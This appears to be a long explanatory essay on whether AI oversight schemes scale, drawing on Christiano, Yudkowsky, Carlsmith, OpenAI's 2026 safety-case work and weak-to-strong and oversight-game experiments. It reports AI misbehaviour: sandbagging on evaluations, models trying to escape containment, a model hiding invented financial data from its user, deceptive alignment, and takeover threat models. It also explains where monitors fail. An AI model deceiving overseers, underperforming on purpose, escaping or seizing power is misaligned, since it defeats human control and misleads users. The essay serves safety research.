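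Researchers can get a warning by measuring what a system can do when asked to try, without waiting for it to try on its own. In the reward-button example, they could ask the learner to manipulate a volunteer and watch its success rate climb towards 90%. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar test of containment at OpenAI, in which teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the live internet or escape the company's security boundaries. InfoCom reports that such exercises uncovered a series of weaknesses.

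These tests work only if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging, or intentionally underperforming, among the capabilities the company was still learning to evaluate. Deliberately failing a test now could help a model escape later.

A 2026 incident at OpenAI fits both sides of the dispute. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some staff access to a model that could work on a problem for a long time, and the model failed in new ways that existing tests hadn't caught. Yudkowsky's argument predicts surprises like this when a system gains a new ability. But OpenAI reported no irreversible harm, and it paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that releasing models in stages had proved its value.

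Some deception has also appeared well before superintelligence. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. This counts against the strongest version of the fourth premise, in which no deception is visible until it is too late. However, supervisors can only report the deception they catch. Suppose a model has 100 ways of misleading people, and its developers find and remove the 90 that their tests can detect. The model is now safer, but it still has ten ways of misleading people, and the tests no longer show that it misleads anyone.

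The fourth premise is therefore the hardest to settle and, for people who accept it, the most important. Premises one to three give reasons to expect that repairs will be late or expensive, but if the fourth is true of even one catastrophic failure, developers won't know they need a repair.

### The objection that good outcomes don't require this much

When the Alignment Forum republished Christiano's 2017 essay in January 2019, one commenter agreed with its research directions but was more conflicted about its requirements, which seemed very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for things to go well. The commenter understood Christiano to mean that researchers should aim for something they know would be sufficient, and aim lower only if they find a fundamental obstacle.

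But the requirements might be impossible to meet without anyone being able to prove it. The commenter imagined researchers working for years to make an AI that they know is robust, without ever succeeding or proving that success is impossible. Meanwhile, every AI that people actually train turns out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, so the researchers could have spent those years on something useful.

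This objection is more persuasive to someone who already expects things to go well. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI wouldn't cause human extinction by working against people, even without further intervention from those most concerned about the long-term future. His estimate didn't take other researchers' opinions into account. At 90%, a scalable scheme is probably unnecessary. But a 10% chance of extinction would be an extraordinary risk to accept, so the same estimate could also be a good reason to do the research.

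Christiano had answered part of the objection in the essay. He thought it was very hard to say in advance what is impossible. He saw no fundamental obstruction to a secure, competitive and scalable scheme, and until someone found such an obstruction, he thought there was a significant probability that the problem was solvable, perhaps with slightly weaker requirements. If there was an obstruction, he wanted to understand it in detail so that researchers could direct their work better and society could prepare institutions to deal with the limits of its control schemes.

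This works well if researchers find either a solution or an obstruction. The commenter worried they would find neither. Suppose there is a 20% chance of finding a scalable scheme, a 10% chance of finding a clear obstruction, and a 70% chance of years of work that settles nothing. Christiano's answer covers the first two outcomes. Whether the work is a good bet depends largely on what researchers would learn from it in the third.

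Someone who fails to prove that a scheme is scalable may still learn a lot, including which assumption the scheme depends on. For example, a designer might realize that a scheme is safe only until the AI learns a password. Knowing this is useful to anyone who decides to use the scheme anyway. The commenter was pessimistic about this kind of conceptual work and doubted that theory and experiments would ever show clearly what is impossible, but held this view less firmly because conceptual thinking has been very important in a few cases.

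Nearly ten years after the essay, nobody seems to have found a solution or an obstruction that researchers agree on, which is roughly what the commenter feared. This is only weak evidence for the objection, because Christiano remarked in 2017 that researchers rarely considered his requirements explicitly. The objection is strongest if everyone works on the same demanding goal, and much weaker if some researchers pursue it while others improve the schemes that developers already use.

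### A standard for research or a condition for training

Christiano's argument is about what researchers should work on, though people sometimes treat it as an argument about what developers may build. Failing to find a scalable scheme is a reason to keep looking if scalability is a standard for research, but a reason to stop training more capable AI if scalability is a condition for that training.

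Even Yudkowsky, whose omnipotence test is the strictest version of the idea, didn't make it a condition for building AI. In 2022 he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out one vital engineering task if its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50%. He thought existing methods fell far short of even that standard. He also thought refusing to build such an AI would only delay the problem, because others would build one within a few years.

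By 2026, whether to set a condition for training had become a practical question. On 6 September, Pachocki published his warning that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Ten days later, OpenAI itself said the same about the whole industry, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

Pachocki's reasons have a lot to do with scalability in Christiano's sense. In one of the two main methods of alignment training he describes, an AI usually grades the model's actions against a written set of principles. This can work very well in the average case, but it depends on whether training covered the right situations. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

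The other method relies on good examples in a model's pretraining data. Pachocki says this is not robust to further training. A model trained to achieve very hard objectives can learn to twist its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them. Both methods may therefore weaken as models become more capable. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which might otherwise reveal the problem, also weakens.

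But his conclusion is milder than a ban on training without a scalable scheme, because the words "at maximum speed" leave room for slower scaling. He wants confidence in safety to limit how fast AI grows, and he wants widely mandated safety bars that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems. He also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. So he feels the pressure that the third premise describes, even though he warns against scaling at maximum speed.

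On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a more specific condition. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI extends the idea from deployment to training and suggests guidelines for technical safeguards, everyday operations and incident investigations.

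This goes further than OpenAI's 2025 framework. Under that framework, systems with High capability needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and only those with Critical capability also needed them during development. The September proposal covers every frontier training run of this type. But it isn't yet a strict test. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

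The reason it gives is the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability. A safety case therefore differs from a proof of scalability, because it can be good for one model and worthless for the next. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe because it can't escape from a particular sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can reach. Christiano would say that the sandbox isn't scalable, and the developer could agree and still train the model responsibly.

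A condition of this kind requires developers to state their assumptions before each run, which should reduce the wishful thinking behind the first premise. If they must stop until the next case is ready, capability can't grow faster than repairs are made, which is the concern in the second premise. The condition does nothing by itself about competition, so the third premise is a reason to apply it to all developers. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements based on a system's capabilities.

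The fourth premise remains a problem. If a dangerous ability appears without warning, the developer's evidence may look as good before the training run that produces the ability as it did before the previous run. The safety case would then have to show why good results on earlier models should carry over to the new one, which requires at least a little scalability.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI said these requirements slowed its releases, and that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. It also said it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relied heavily on security and sandboxing. At each stage it asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for that model's capabilities and access, so it has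 to reassess them for a more capable model or for the same model with more access.

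## Whether human goals show that the requirement is reasonable

One argument for requiring an AI's good behaviour to survive any increase in capability is that people already have goals like this. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A woman who doesn't want this to happen has an objection that doesn't depend on her lacking the factories to do it herself. If she became cleverer, richer or more powerful, we would expect her to dislike the idea as much as before and to be better at preventing it. It therefore seems reasonable to ask the same of an AI, although the requirement can sound extravagant.

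The woman differs from a shop assistant who leaves the till alone only because there is a camera above it. He behaves as honestly as anyone on an ordinary day, but he will take the money when the camera breaks. Under the omnipotence test, the woman still won't make a universe of paperclips, but the assistant will empty the till.

Someone who compares AI goals with human goals might be claiming that lasting goals are possible, that an AI without them is defective, or that people are a good model for building an AI that has them. These claims need different evidence.

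### Goals that survive greater ability

One general reason to expect some goals to last is that people judge every plan, including plans to become more powerful, by what they want now. If a drug would double someone's intelligence but make her love paperclips, she has a reason to refuse it.

Becoming better at reasoning needn't change her goals either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at a choice of what to value. If an engineer is wrong about the strength of steel, her bridge will fall down. Disliking paperclips has no comparable consequence, so someone who dislikes them can learn a great deal about the world without any pressure to change her mind about them.

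This is a good answer to the view that growing ability must eventually remove every restraint. However, paperclips are an easy case because nobody is tempted by them. Promises that would be profitable to break are a harder case, and power makes such temptations more common. For example, a mayor's record of turning down small bribes doesn't show that she would refuse a much larger one.

Bad goals can persist for the same reason as good ones. The paperclip-making AI would refuse a drug that made it love people, and no experiment would prove its goal wrong. Developers therefore want a goal to persist only if it is the right one, and would rather be able to change one that is slightly wrong.

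### Restraint that depends on weakness

Under the omnipotence test, an AI that is safe only because it is weak has a bug. People often judge each other this way. Most of us would be alarmed to learn that a neighbour would kill us if he could get away with it, even if he never could.

But societies rely on incentives as well as good character. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill says that rebellions are rare in rich democracies because people have too much to lose. He suggests making AI systems similarly risk-averse, so that a misaligned AI might accept a guaranteed modest payout instead of gambling on taking over the world.

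To see how far this could work, suppose a successful takeover would give an AI 100 units of resources and a failed one would leave it with nothing. A risk-neutral AI compares average amounts. A risk-averse one might value resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less to it. The table shows the payout at which each AI would be indifferent between the deal and the gamble:

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Risk-neutral AI | Risk-averse AI |
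|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 |
| 99% | 99 | 98 |

While the AI is fairly weak, risk aversion greatly reduces how much people must hand over to keep the peace. Once a takeover is almost certain to succeed, they would have to hand over almost everything anyway. This dependence on the AI's weakness is what the omnipotence test is meant to expose, though the deal could still be very valuable in the years before the AI reaches the bottom row.

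Human practice therefore supports a fairly mild norm. We prefer people whose restraint doesn't depend on weakness, and we keep police and elections because we can't always tell who those people are. We still deal with people who might behave badly if they were omnipotent, and few of us could prove that we wouldn't. The norm becomes more compelling as the difference in power grows, because protections such as police and elections stop working against someone who is powerful enough.

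### Building an AI that cares the way people do

If some people have lasting good goals, developers could try to copy whatever produces them. *Foom & Doom 2*, a post about the technical difficulty of alignment, argues that an intelligent observer wouldn't become kind just by watching others.

In the post's example, a man called Ahmed is standing in a queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that people who stand there get ice cream after a few minutes. This gives her a reason to join only if she already likes ice cream. Most people have innate drives to fit in and to care how others feel, so watching Ahmed can change what they want. According to the post, psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about other people accidentally taught them to fake empathy better.

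Developers could copy either these drives or the behaviour they produce. Today's language models mostly copy the behaviour. They first learn to continue human-written text, in which people who act kindly usually aren't plotting a betrayal. The post argues that models have inherited this pattern, and that this is a good reason to feel better about them than about AI in general.

Later training might spoil the inheritance. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 54% of a model's behaviour is reliably kind, 6% is kind until betrayal would benefit the model, and 40% is rude or incoherent. Training on human ratings can remove the rude and incoherent behaviour, but raters can't tell the two sorts of kindness apart. The model ends up 90% reliably kind and 10% treacherous. Its behaviour looks perfect, but the ratio of reliable to treacherous kindness is still nine to one. Training that rewards success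 at hard tasks by any means could then increase the treacherous share. The post describes the same sequence with pie charts, which it calls oversimplified.

According to the post, a future kind of AI will learn from reward alone, without imitating human text. Its developers would have to write a reward function that makes kindness seem good in itself, and nobody knows how to do that.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more optimistic about language models. It argues that knowledge serves values and can't be separated from them, and that language models are intelligent because they have absorbed many human values. But an AI can understand what honesty means without caring about it, just as the observer can understand that Ahmed is sad without feeling sorry for him. Human goals are therefore a useful hint about design, to a degree that depends on how much future systems still learn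 from people.

### A goal is different from supervision

The woman still dislikes paperclips when nobody is watching her. But people apply an oversight method to an AI from outside, and it can fail even if the AI's goals haven't changed.

A person's values can last as her abilities grow, but that gives us no reason to expect a method of judging her work to stay reliable. Suppose a violin pupil becomes much better than her teacher. She may hate cruelty to animals all her life, but his marks will stop being a good guide to her playing once she can hear things that he can't. On Arbital, Christiano uses "scalable" for techniques, so his requirement is about the teacher's method more than the pupil's character.

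A defender of the analogy could reply that the teacher's work may be finished by then. If an oversight method gives an AI a lasting good goal while the supervisor can still judge the AI's behavior, the method doesn't have to work afterwards. This would be an attractive way to meet the requirement, because the control scheme as a whole would scale even though the supervision didn't.

It would work only if the goal formed early enough and survived everything that came later. The pupil leaves school, but developers keep training their AI systems, and Pachocki warned that good values learned earlier may not survive the later training. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) considers what happens when people choose which AI systems to restore after failures. It likewise concludes that even successfully established alignment can erode once restrictions on deployment disappear.

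Christiano's reasons for requiring scalability, given in his 2017 essay *Desiderata for AI alignment*, concern over-optimistic forecasts, rapid progress and the effort of continual repair. They don't depend on human goals, so someone could reject the paperclip analogy and still accept all of them.

### One forbidden outcome leaves many others

A woman who doesn't want a universe of paperclips might still want a universe of statues of herself. Her dislike of paperclips could even make her more dangerous, because the surest way to stop somebody else from building a paperclip-making AI is to control what everyone builds.

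In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith makes a similar point about AI. The classic argument that a powerful AI would take over the world also applies to an AI with perfect long-term values, because it too could do more with more power. It would use the world well, but people would still have lost control.

He therefore hopes to build AI systems that reject certain kinds of action rather than try to bring about the right future. A person who rejects lying in this way won't lie now even if her refusal will lead her to tell five lies later. Similarly, such an AI would check whether an action follows its instructions rather than try to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime, so it would have no reason to stop people from switching it off. Someone who refuses to take away other people's choices is a better model for this than someone who hates paperclips.

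Rules about actions have gaps too. Carlsmith discusses the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI barred from one route to its goal finds a similar one that its rules don't cover. Suppose each rule blocks 90% of the remaining ways to take over. Three rules will probably leave no way open to an AI that starts with twenty, but they will leave a thousand open to a more capable AI that starts with a million.

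Carlsmith thinks this problem is most serious when an AI has very many ways to take over. It would affect even an AI that closely matched human ideals of virtue. He would limit the AI's options as well as shaping its motives, and he asks only that it behave safely on the tasks and at the capability level developers have in mind. That may be a sensible aim, but it avoids the scalability requirement instead of showing how to meet it.

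### People with unlimited power

No one has ever had anything close to the power described in the omnipotence test. In an essay passage headed "Human paperclippers?", Carlsmith asks whether ordinary human values would pass the test.

He begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. If a very powerful AI had nearly all our values but no sense of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated forever. The general argument is a version of Goodhart's law. Two sets of values may agree about every ordinary situation, but a powerful optimizer searches far beyond them. The outcome it finds might be the best possible according to one set of values and no better than a random outcome according to the other.

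Carlsmith points out that this argument sets no lower limit on how different the values have to be, so it might also apply between people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with blissful lives inside a simulation. If they still felt that way after careful reflection, they would be like paperclip-maximizing AIs from Yudkowsky's point of view. Even two people who both want to maximize pleasure might disagree slightly about what the best pleasure is, and each might see the other's ideal future as nearly worthless.

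He also borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that we should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, though, their theories lead to very different worlds. Alexander's utilitarian covers the universe with rats on heroin, while his believer has everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. These are caricatures, but they show that we learn little about extreme cases from agreement about familiar ones.

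People might agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Alternatively, selfish wants might have a limit, so that someone with plenty for herself and her family starts to care about strangers. Carlsmith replies that if this solves the problem for people, developers could try to limit an AI's wants in the same way.

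If any small difference in values is fatal, nobody can trust anyone else with the future. People can't even trust their future selves, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He suspects that the assumptions behind the argument need changing. If small differences in values between people turn out not to be disastrous, small differences between people and AI systems might not be either.

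Human goals can be judged by two standards. Under the stricter one, a person passes only if she would arrange the whole universe in a way that somebody else considers close to perfect, and quite possibly nobody would. Arbital's omnipotence test is easier because it requires only that an agent not be destructive, and it allows the agent to pause. A woman who suddenly became omnipotent and did nothing until she had consulted everyone else would pass this test, whatever she thought about endless bliss.

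We don't know how many people would do that. Ordinary life gives us plenty of evidence that people can keep their goals after a promotion, but none that they would keep them if they had unlimited power. They formed those goals while others could refuse them, argue with them and vote them out, and unlimited power would remove all of these checks at once. The people around a ruler also have strong reasons to flatter her, so her values might change even if she meant to keep them.

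### Contraception as a counterexample

Yudkowsky argues for the opposite conclusion with the example of contraception, in which natural selection is like the developer and people are like an AI that went wrong. Human goals did persist as people became more capable, since people still wanted sex and affection. But these goals were only loosely connected with the reproduction that natural selection favoured, and contraception let people pursue them without reproducing.

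Natural selection and AI training both favour whatever produces good results, without directly checking the goals behind them. In both cases, greater ability can later open up options that weren't available during selection or training.

AI training also differs from natural selection in big ways. Natural selection could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith notes that language models, by contrast, learn what helpfulness and honesty mean early in their training, so later training can use those concepts. He acknowledges that a model might understand them without caring about them.

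His earlier report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), adds that natural selection acts on genomes, which build brains that learn values. Culture also shapes those values, and nothing in human evolution clearly corresponds to an AI's chance of escaping from its developers. For a closer comparison, he suggests imagining that human technology stays at its current level while selection continues for vastly longer. Ideally, selection would act directly on whole brains that already understood evolution.

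People might then come to value spreading their genes for its own sake. Or they might spread them only to gain power for some other goal in the long run, which would make them like a deceptively aligned AI. Carlsmith offers this only as a loose aid to intuition, and it is hard to say which outcome is more likely.

Evolution also involved no testing in advance. A developer can put a model into thousands of simulated situations, including ones where it has new options, and retrain it if it behaves badly. People who use contraception aren't hiding anything, so this kind of test would have revealed the problem long before contraceptives went on sale. The evolution analogy is therefore better evidence about training that nobody checks than about training that developers check carefully. It provides little evidence about an AI that deliberately deceives its developers.

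### Breeding for friendliness

Christiano thinks natural selection is a fairly weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks people bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a readiness to accept correction) would quite likely show both traits throughout the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly people carefully ran the breeding programme at every stage, he finds it plausible that it would break down only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

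Christiano's proposed programme is closer to AI training than the paperclip analogy is, because it includes the people who do the selecting. It also resembles iterated amplification, in which each generation of systems helps to train the next. But nobody has run the programme, and Christiano expects it to break down eventually. If he is right, it would take developers a long way but would not be scalable in the strictest sense.

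A member of MIRI's staff objected that selection works only on traits the selector can see. Tigers are bright orange, but they can hide from their prey, which can't easily distinguish orange from green. Breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces also got dogs with trouble breathing. With dogs or people, the breeder at least starts from a familiar animal whose traits vary in fairly predictable ways. A neural network might differ from what its developers want in many more ways, some of which might matter only when it is used outside of tests.

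A critic replied that developers have an advantage over breeders, because they can show a network billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and networks seem to be biased towards simple patterns that fit the examples. Training has produced language models that speak perfect English, which nobody could breed a dog to do. The critic still considered the situation very dangerous, because developers may not know which examples would produce the right behaviour in new situations. The MIRI employee accepted that the bias towards simplicity is real but didn't think it was strong enough to solve the problem.

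Harsher selection isn't necessarily better. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* finds that penalties can favour genuine alignment, but that very strong ones may favour the mere appearance of compliance if the people applying them can't judge behaviour accurately. A breeder who removes every dog that growls might get gentle dogs or dogs that bite without growling.

It also matters who does the selecting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* considers present language models essentially helpful, but warns against giving AI agents the power to copy themselves. If the copies varied, the ones that spread best would become more common, whether or not they were useful to people. They might compete with us for electricity, for instance. People would no longer be doing the selecting, so evolution would again be a better analogy than breeding.

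### What the analogy can support

The paperclip analogy makes it reasonable to look for AI goals that don't depend on the AI being weak, since at least some human goals persist through large gains in ability. It also suggests a specific test, in which developers give an AI more knowledge or more options and check whether it still behaves well.

The analogy with human goals can't show that any training method will produce such a goal, or that supervision must keep working once the AI has one. It also gives developers no way to recognize the goal, because the honest woman and the shop assistant behave identically while the camera is on. And it isn't enough to make scalability a condition for building AI, because people rightly trust each other with limited power long before anyone has proved what they would do with unlimited power. Justifying that condition requires evidence about how soon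 control schemes fail, how quickly people can repair them and whether there is any warning before they fail.

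## What experiments and current systems show

Researchers cannot yet test whether people can supervise a superhuman AI, so they use stand-ins. A small model or a person without specialist knowledge supervises a more capable model. These experiments work only because someone else knows the correct answers, as the experts did in Bowman and colleagues' studies.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

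In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), part of OpenAI's superalignment work, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used small models to teach large ones. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and used its score, the ceiling, as an estimate of the large model's full ability on the task.

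They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the comparison copy 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the comparison copy, for a score of 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from perfect labels scores 1.

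A student model can beat its teacher because a large model already knows a lot before this training starts. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher only has to bring out what the student knows. But the student might also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes, since the training rewards it for doing so. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over many examples, but a weak model tends to go wrong on particular kinds of question.

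The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing in its initial training as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as the much older GPT-2. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

The results were much worse when the task was predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. Reward models make this prediction, so this task is the closest to the party planner's problem. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They also found no method that worked in every setting. In follow-up tests in EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, only the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

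Scores have since risen sharply on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study that Import AI (2026) covered in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a half-billion-parameter model teach a four-billion-parameter one which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Claude agents working as researchers recovered 0.97 in five days.

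The best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, so the weak result may not reflect a fundamental limit. The agents also raised their scores in several ways the researchers hadn't intended or predicted.

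It is hard to say what the 0.97 result means for a superhuman student. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time, and calculating that score requires correct answers. Developers supervising a superhuman model would not have those answers, so they would have to choose a method without this feedback.

Burns and colleagues give two more reasons their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Their large models had read plenty of text by people who were good at the tasks, whereas superhuman answers may not appear in any text. Future models will also probably understand in detail how people think, so they could more easily learn to reproduce a human supervisor's errors. The large models in the experiment may have had no comparable understanding of the small models that supervised them.

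### Oversight as a contest

A weak teacher's student isn't trying to fool it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied games in which the stronger side is trying. They call the supervisor the Guard and its opponent Houdini, and rate both with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

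p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Each model has a general rating and a separate rating for each role in each game. For general ability, the researchers used Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill in a role depends on general ability in three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play at all, so getting a little smarter doesn't help. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line. It levels off when the model already plays as well as anyone can, like a perfect noughts-and-crosses player.

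The researchers first tested this on a game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings roughly followed the three stages. Weaker models fitted the pattern less well, perhaps because Chatbot Arena measures people's preferences as well as intelligence.

For scalable oversight, the important question is which side benefits more as general ability grows. Engels and colleagues found different answers in four games:

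| Game | The supervisor's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay about level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Both sides improve, supervisors faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find hidden sabotage in a program | Both sides improve, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
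| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the escaping AI stays about level | 9.4% |

The last column is the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the original supervisor in general ability. It assumes that developers can use intermediate supervisors and choose the best number of them.

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time, though it is much higher than the rates in the other games. In Wargames, it isn't enough for supervisors to improve faster than their opponents, because they start so far behind in skill that they still usually lose at this gap.

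The trends might also be misleading. Recchia and colleagues point out that the debate questions didn't get harder as the models improved. A more capable judge may have known more of the answers without being any better at assessing the arguments. In the coding game, stronger saboteurs did better because they more often produced a program that worked at all, not because they fooled the Guard more often once their sabotage worked. At least part of their advantage may therefore disappear once every model can program well.

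All four games are simpler than real supervision. In Wargames, for example, each side submits a list of actions and a third model decides what happens. An AI that can invent a convincing escape might not be able to carry it out, and a monitor that wins the game might miss a real escape.

### A ladder of supervisors

Methods such as recursive reward modelling avoid a large gap between supervisor and system by having each newly trusted model supervise a slightly more capable one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

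The following illustration uses their equations but not their measured ratings. Suppose a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability, because the task favours the supervisor. Each step then succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10^((gap − 400)/400)), where the gap is the difference in general ability at that step. Developers need to bridge a total gap of 400 points, and every step has to succeed:

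| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Smaller steps are safer, but each extra step adds another chance to fail. Two steps are best here.

The highest achievable chance of success falls as the total gap grows. It is 33% at 800 points, using four steps, and 19% at 1,200 points, using six. The supervisors have the same 400-point advantage at every step, but more steps have to succeed as the gap grows, so a scheme like this can help a lot at first without being scalable.

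It would do much better if the supervisors' advantage grew with each step. Suppose the advantage is 400 points at the first step and grows by 200 at each later one, while the gap at each step is 200. The chances of success at successive steps are then 76%, 91%, 97%, 99% and so on. The chance that all the steps succeed levels off at about 66%, however many steps there are. Most of the danger is in the first step, so developers would benefit most from extra care there. But the advantage would stop growing if supervisors reached the point where more intelligence no longer improved their play.

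The model depends on some large assumptions. It multiplies together each step's chance of success, which is correct only if failures are independent. If one type of deception fools every supervisor on the ladder, later steps add no new chance of catching it. The model also assumes that each newly supervised system is fully trustworthy once its step succeeds. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, using models they had prompted to deceive, and they acknowledge that mistakes in a real ladder might build up or cancel out.

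Developers may also have to repeat the whole process. Engels and colleagues define a control half-life as the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50%, assuming any failure is permanent. If each round has a 42% chance of failing, as in the two-step case above, the half-life is little more than one round. With a 1% chance, it is 69 rounds. A scheme can therefore be too unreliable to use for long even if it works as well in every generation as in the first.

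### When people check a model's answers

Human supervisors have weaknesses that an Elo rating doesn't describe. Recchia and colleagues studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered exactly three of the four correctly.

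People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Some participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This didn't clearly improve their overall accuracy, though they did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong.

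In 72 conversations, participants gave the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions, worked out the answer from what the model told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions probably wouldn't work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

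The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants saw the model's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of things to check, written by the model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Neither group did better than the model, which was right 75% of the time.

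On average, the research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what we already believe. Suppose a model says a contract is void and cites a real law that doesn't apply to it. Someone who looks up the law and finds that it exists may become more convinced that the contract is void. The pattern persisted in a second group, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

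Another ten people answered the questions without AI help. They did about as well, at 73%, and the best two scored roughly 90% and 88%, higher than anyone among the 106 people in the main experiment. Two others did very badly, and ten people are too few to show that seeing the model's answer did any harm. These results do suggest that choosing good supervisors could matter more than giving average ones a checklist.

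The experiments used OpenAI models from 2023, fairly simple forms of help and people who weren't experts. But better models might make it even harder for supervisors to do better than they would by agreeing with the model. Suppose a judge corrects half of a model's wrong answers and overrules 2% of its right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, the judge raises accuracy to 86%, but if the model is right 99% of the time, the judge lowers accuracy to about 97.5%.

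The judge might still be worth having, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. A person who simply agrees with the model will catch none of its errors, so catching half of a few catastrophic ones could easily justify some unnecessary corrections.

### When a model checks another model's work

AI judges can be too deferential as well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In the basic version, the stronger model gave an answer and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. In both versions, the judge could see the whole problem, and the researchers could check the answers automatically.

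In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Those judges also approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This reduction is especially useful for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to give more answers like it.

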